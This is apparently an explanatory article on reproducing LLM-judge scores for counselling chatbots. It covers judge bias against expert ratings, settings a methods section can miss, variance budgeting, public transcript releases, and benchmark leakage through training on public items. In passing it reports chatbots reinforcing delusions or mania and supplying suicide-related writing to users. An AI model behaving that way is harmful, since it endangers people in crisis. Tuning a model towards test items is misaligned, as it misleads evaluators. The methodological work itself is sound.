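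### When repeatable scores reverse the conclusion

On overall quality, most of the judges were also wrong about whether the structured prompt improved GPT-4 Turbo. A constant overestimate alone would matter little to a team that only wanted to make that comparison.

| Rater | Partnership: short prompt | Partnership: structured prompt | Overall: short prompt | Overall: structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
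| Experts | 2.09 | 3.20 | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.61 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.50 | 4.42 | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.00 | 3.19 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.94 | 3.83 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured prompt on both measures. All four judges agreed on partnership, change talk and empathy. But GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 gave the short prompt the higher overall score, Opus scored the two almost equally, and only Gemini matched the experts' order. Repeated runs of GPT-5.5 would probably have produced the same wrong answer.

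The transcripts suggest a reason. With the short prompt, GPT-4 Turbo gave advice almost immediately and then spent much of the session encouraging the client. The judges' instructions for overall quality covered the counsellor's attitude, including acceptance, openness and belief in the client's strengths, and constant encouragement fits that description fairly well. In their written reasons, the judges often praised a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained of premature advice and shallow reflection of feelings.

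Kiuchi and colleagues describe the experts' overall item as a summary of the counsellor's quality. If the experts were not given the judges' definition, part of the disagreement comes from the two groups answering different questions. A second team could test this by giving both groups the same wording. Six sessions per counsellor is also a small sample, though the same sessions produced a clear difference on partnership.

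The main finding held when the judges changed. In the first version of the study, the judges were o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they overrated overall quality by about 1.5 to 2 points. The newer judges overrated it by 1.17 to 1.93 points, which is only a little better. This is good evidence that the problem is not limited to one generation of models, at least for these transcripts and this rubric.

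The experts' reliability, by contrast, fell sharply between versions. The first version gave a single expert's reliability as 0.90 for partnership, which implies very strong agreement, and 0.79 for sustain talk. The revised version gave 0.26 and 0.03. Both versions report 162 expert ratings per measure, so the ratings seem to be the same or nearly so, and most of the change probably came from the method of calculation. No session had ratings from all fifteen experts, and the revised analysis used a statistical model that can handle missing ratings.

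The public archive includes the transcripts, prompts, analysis code and judges' scores, but only summaries of the experts' ratings. Another team would need each expert's score for each session to repeat a reliability calculation.

Kiuchi and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning they filed their plan publicly in advance. They planned to collect 198 ratings per measure from 11 experts but collected 162 from 15. They also filed amendments as the study grew. They filed the one that added Fable 5 after collecting its scores but before running the analyses that included them. This is a weaker safeguard than registering before any data exist, because researchers who have seen the scores could in principle choose an analysis to suit them. Because the amendments are dated, readers can still see which decisions came late.

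### Settings that a methods section can miss

A team that downloaded the 2024 code and ran it today would not repeat the original procedure exactly, even if all the models were still available, because the code left several settings at their defaults. One of these, top-p, limits the model to the most probable next words, whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. Anthropic's default was 0.999 in April 2024, and the company lowered it to 0.99 in 2025. The effect is probably small, but the team would get no warning of it from the code.

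A model name may not identify the exact version a study used. The study's records list the Claude model as "claude-3-opus-20240229", which identifies one dated version, but list the OpenAI model only as "gpt-4-turbo". A developer can switch an undated name to a newer version, so a team should record the date of every run and any more exact identifier that the provider returns.

Reasoning settings control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Kiuchi and colleagues ran three of the judges at both a lower setting and the maximum. Averaged over the five measures, the gap between judge and experts changed by no more than 0.14 points, but individual measures changed more. Opus overrated overall quality by 0.83 points at the lower setting and 1.17 at the maximum, and Gemini overrated change talk by 0.43 and 0.83. More reasoning did not bring the judges closer to the experts.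 If a paper omitted the setting, another team could get scores that differed by a third of a point and not know why.

How a model is accessed can also affect the results. The team's account had no access to Fable 5 through the developer interface (API), so they used it through Claude Code, a programming tool, after replacing the tool's usual instructions with their own. GPT-5.5 received the rubric but not the separate instruction, given to the other judges, to act as an expert supervisor. The study therefore compares four complete set-ups, and differences in their results may not come from the models alone.

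Regenerating the sessions would add more variation. The simulated client ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable words and so respond almost identically to identical messages. But the counsellors ran at 0.7 or 1.0, so their wording could change from run to run. Once a counsellor phrased its first reply differently, the client would be answering a different message, and after ten exchanges the new session might have little in common with the original.

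Saved transcripts are the only part of such a study that will not change, so new judges can score old sessions even after every model involved is no longer available. But the transcripts reflect the models that generated them, and a judge that detects the clumsy advice of 2024 chatbots may still miss the subtler faults of a current one.

### Which repetition to buy

The Japanese study has three scores for every session but only one session for each pairing of client and counsellor. It can therefore show how much the judges' scores vary between runs, but not how much sessions between the same client and counsellor vary. A team with money for more data has to choose between adding clients, running more sessions with the same clients, and judging the same sessions more times.

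A small pilot can settle this. In an invented example, a team has 20 clients each hold three conversations with the chatbot, and the judge scores every conversation three times on a six-point scale. The team can then separate the differences between repeated scores of the same conversation, between conversations with the same client, and between clients.

1. Repeated scores of the same conversation have a variance of 0.10. This is the judging variance, $\sigma_J^2$.
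2. The average scores of conversations with the same client have a variance of 0.333. Each average still contains a third of the judging variance, so the conversations themselves contribute $\sigma_V^2 = 0.333 - 0.10/3 = 0.30$.
3. The clients' averages have a variance of 0.311. A third of the 0.333 is left over from the conversations, so the clients contribute $\sigma_C^2 = 0.311 - 0.333/3 = 0.20$.

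If the full benchmark has $c$ clients, $v$ conversations per client and $j$ scores per conversation, the variance of the chatbot's final average is

$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{c}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{cv}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{cvj}.$$

Extra judging reduces only the last term. Extra conversations reduce the last two, and extra clients reduce all three.

Comparing two chatbots on the same clients changes the calculation, because some clients are difficult for every chatbot and that difficulty cancels out of the difference. Suppose the client variance is 0.20, with 0.15 coming from this shared difficulty and 0.05 from clients who suit one chatbot better than another. The variance of the difference is then twice the formula's result, with 0.05 in place of 0.20.

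| Design, per chatbot | Conversations | Judge scores | 95% margin, one chatbot | 95% margin, difference between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clients, one conversation, one score | 50 | 50 | ±0.21 | ±0.26 |
| Same conversations, three scores each | 50 | 150 | ±0.20 | ±0.24 |
| 50 clients, three conversations each | 150 | 150 | ±0.16 | ±0.17 |
| 150 clients, one conversation each | 150 | 150 | ±0.12 | ±0.15 |

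With these figures, tripling the judging would gain the team almost nothing for the money. New clients help most if the team wants to know how well one chatbot would do with clients in general. If it wants to compare two chatbots, three conversations with each existing client work almost as well as adding 100 new clients, and the team doesn't have to write and check 100 more profiles.

Whether rescoring is worthwhile depends on the pilot's results. If the pilot showed a judging variance of 0.30 and a conversation variance of 0.10, scoring the same 50 conversations three times would reduce the margin for the difference from ±0.26 to ±0.20. Rescoring would then be worthwhile, because a judge can rescore a saved transcript in one call, while a new 20-turn session takes 20 calls.

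Few teams publish enough to make this calculation. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, came fairly close with SIM-VAIL, generating three conversations for each pairing of user profile and chatbot. The reliability of 0.75 for a single run means that about a quarter of the variance came from regenerating the conversation and judging it anew. Scoring a few dozen of the saved conversations a second time would separate these two sources.

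Repetition does not correct a judge's bias, which can be much larger than these margins. The four judges in the Japanese study overrated overall quality by 1.50 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 between judges. Replacing one judge with another could therefore shift a chatbot's score by more than the ±0.21 margin in the table.

### Fifty thousand public conversations

Transluce gives other teams far more to work with, having released the transcripts, user profiles, rubrics and more than a million judging results from its August 2026 evaluation. The evaluation covered 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, which came from eight developers and dated from May 2024 to July 2026. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each pairing of user and variant had about four.

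A second team can therefore re-score any part of the study with its own judge at modest cost. It can also recalculate the results with different weights, which is useful because a single reply can contain both good and bad behaviour. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models may urge a user to seek support while supplying the suicide-related writing the user asked for. Transluce judges these two behaviours separately.

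More than 30 clinical experts helped to define and validate the behaviours. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are more exploratory, such as helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide. A team repeating the study will probably find less agreement on the exploratory half, because clinicians have had less chance to settle what a good reply would be.

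Transluce validated the simulated users and the judges with human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real use of ChatGPT and Claude. The usage data can help show whether the simulated users write like real ones. They are much less useful for checking whether a judge correctly recognised a delusion in a transcript, so confidence in the judges rests mainly on the human labels. Another team can check those labels by having its own clinicians label a random sample of the public transcripts.

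Regenerating the conversations is harder. Axios reported that Transluce planned to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026. GPT-4o and other models of its generation are still available through the API, but their developers have removed them from the consumer apps that most people used. In the API tests, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. Nobody can now check how the older models would have done in the apps, where they ran with different instructions and safeguards.

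Transluce used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare current models in the companies' apps and through the API. Apart from banners that point users to sources of help, it did not find the models generally safer in the apps. This makes API tests more informative about what the public experiences, although a company can change its app at any time without changing the model. A paper should always say whether it tested the app or the API.

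An agreement that gives an evaluator special access might also let the developer delay publication or remove findings without readers knowing. Transluce has published a template of the agreements it signed and a disclosure of its operating conditions that follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Publishing the terms lets outsiders look for clauses that would compromise an evaluator's independence, though it doesn't guarantee that independence.

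According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the private conversations. Transluce has released a dataset describing this use, MHUsage, so other teams can make their simulated users more realistic. Those teams cannot check the companies' scan, because that would require the original chats.

### Public questions and secret ones

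Publishing all of a benchmark's conversations and criteria lets developers train chatbots on them, either deliberately or by collecting them along with the rest of the web. A chatbot may then do well on the published cases without being any better at counselling. Weilnhammer and colleagues make this objection to fixed sets of questions, which lose their value as developers tune models towards them.

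Developers can train their models on public test items. This risk is obvious with a benchmark such as MentalHealthBench, because its developer, OpenAI, also trains some of the models that people will test on it. But if the benchmark had been secret, Dixit and Hosseini could not have taken its criteria apart and found that their wording changed the scores. *HealthBench-Psych* also depended on public material, since it selected its conversations from another OpenAI benchmark. In that study, the newest model in each of three product lines scored below its predecessor. Heavy training on the test would normally produce the opposite pattern, so public items do not always inflate scores.

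One compromise is to publish some of the test items and hold back the rest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme to test models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For counselling, a university or public body could keep a set of client profiles and criteria and run the tests itself, rather than give them to developers. Sending a secret item through a model's API still exposes that item to the developer, so the terms of access should forbid training on it.

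The gap between scores on public and secret items can also help detect leakage. Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 80% of 200 public items and 72% of 200 secret ones. The margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so the drop could just about be due to chance. The secret items might also be harder. The team could test a model that predates the benchmark's publication. If its score also drops by eight points, leakage doesn't explain the drop.

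Another approach is to replace the items every year, so that chatbots have not already trained on them. Scores from different years are then hard to compare, because a higher score could come from a better chatbot or easier items. Keeping perhaps a fifth of the items from one year to the next would give the two versions a shared basis for comparison, but those items are the most exposed to training. MindEval instead generates new conversations from fixed profiles, so there is no stored dialogue to memorise. Its profiles and judge instructions are public, so a developer could still train a chatbot to score well with that judge.

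Some material should also stay private because it could enable misuse or undermine the test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding such details while being open about methods, configurations and uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the piece as a case for maximum transparency and gives weapons data and ways around a model's safeguards as examples of what to withhold. The equivalent in counselling would be a transcript in which a chatbot describes a method of suicide, or a script that reliably gets it to do so. A team can remove such passages from the public files and let qualified researchers see them on request. It should mark every cut, because a judge given the shortened transcript can't detect the fault that was removed.

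### What to publish

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-rated transcripts that every new judge scores before it replaces an old one. Suppose a benchmark changes its judge and the average chatbot score rises from 3.6 to 4.1. If the new judge also scores the anchor transcripts 0.5 points higher than the old one did, the chatbots have probably not improved. If the difference between the two judges' scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 across transcripts, 100 anchors would let the team estimate the average shift to within about 0.12 points.

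The anchor transcripts should include bad, middling and excellent sessions, because a new judge may be more lenient than the old one at only one end of the scale. They should also contain the faults that matter most, such as missed hints of suicidal thoughts. Old transcripts gradually stop resembling new ones, so a team can add a new batch with human ratings every year or so, as long as it keeps the existing batches unchanged and reports each batch's results separately.

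A paper that reports judge scores for counselling chatbots should come with the following:

- **Versions and dates.** The exact identifier of every graded model, simulated client and judge, the dates of all runs, the channel (API, app or another tool), and every setting, including those left at their defaults.
- **Full prompts.** The instructions for the chatbot, client and judge, word for word, with the client profiles, the rubric and the role in which each message was sent. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* prints the simulated users' instructions, the judge's scales and the sheet that the human raters received.
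- **Raw transcripts and scores.** Every conversation as the models produced it, the cleaned version that the judge read, and each separate score with the judge's written reason. Averages alone do not allow anyone to estimate run-to-run reliability.
- **Blinding key and order.** Which code stood for which chatbot, whether the codes changed between clients, the order in which each rater saw the material, and the raters' guesses about who wrote it.
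- **Human ratings by rater.** One row per rater, session and measure under anonymous codes, with the raters' professions, their training on the rubric and any connection to the research team or its sponsor.
- **Exclusions.** Failed calls, refusals, unfinished sessions and discarded runs, with the reason for each and the date of the decision. Kiuchi and colleagues left an earlier set of Fable 5 scores out of their analysis but kept it in the public archive.
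- **Uncertainty.** Confidence intervals that treat the client or session as the unit of analysis, the variance from clients, conversations and judging, the analysis code, and a note of which analyses the team planned in advance.
- **A frozen anchor set.** The transcripts, their human ratings and the scores of every judge so far, with a version number and a rule that nobody edits a batch after its release.
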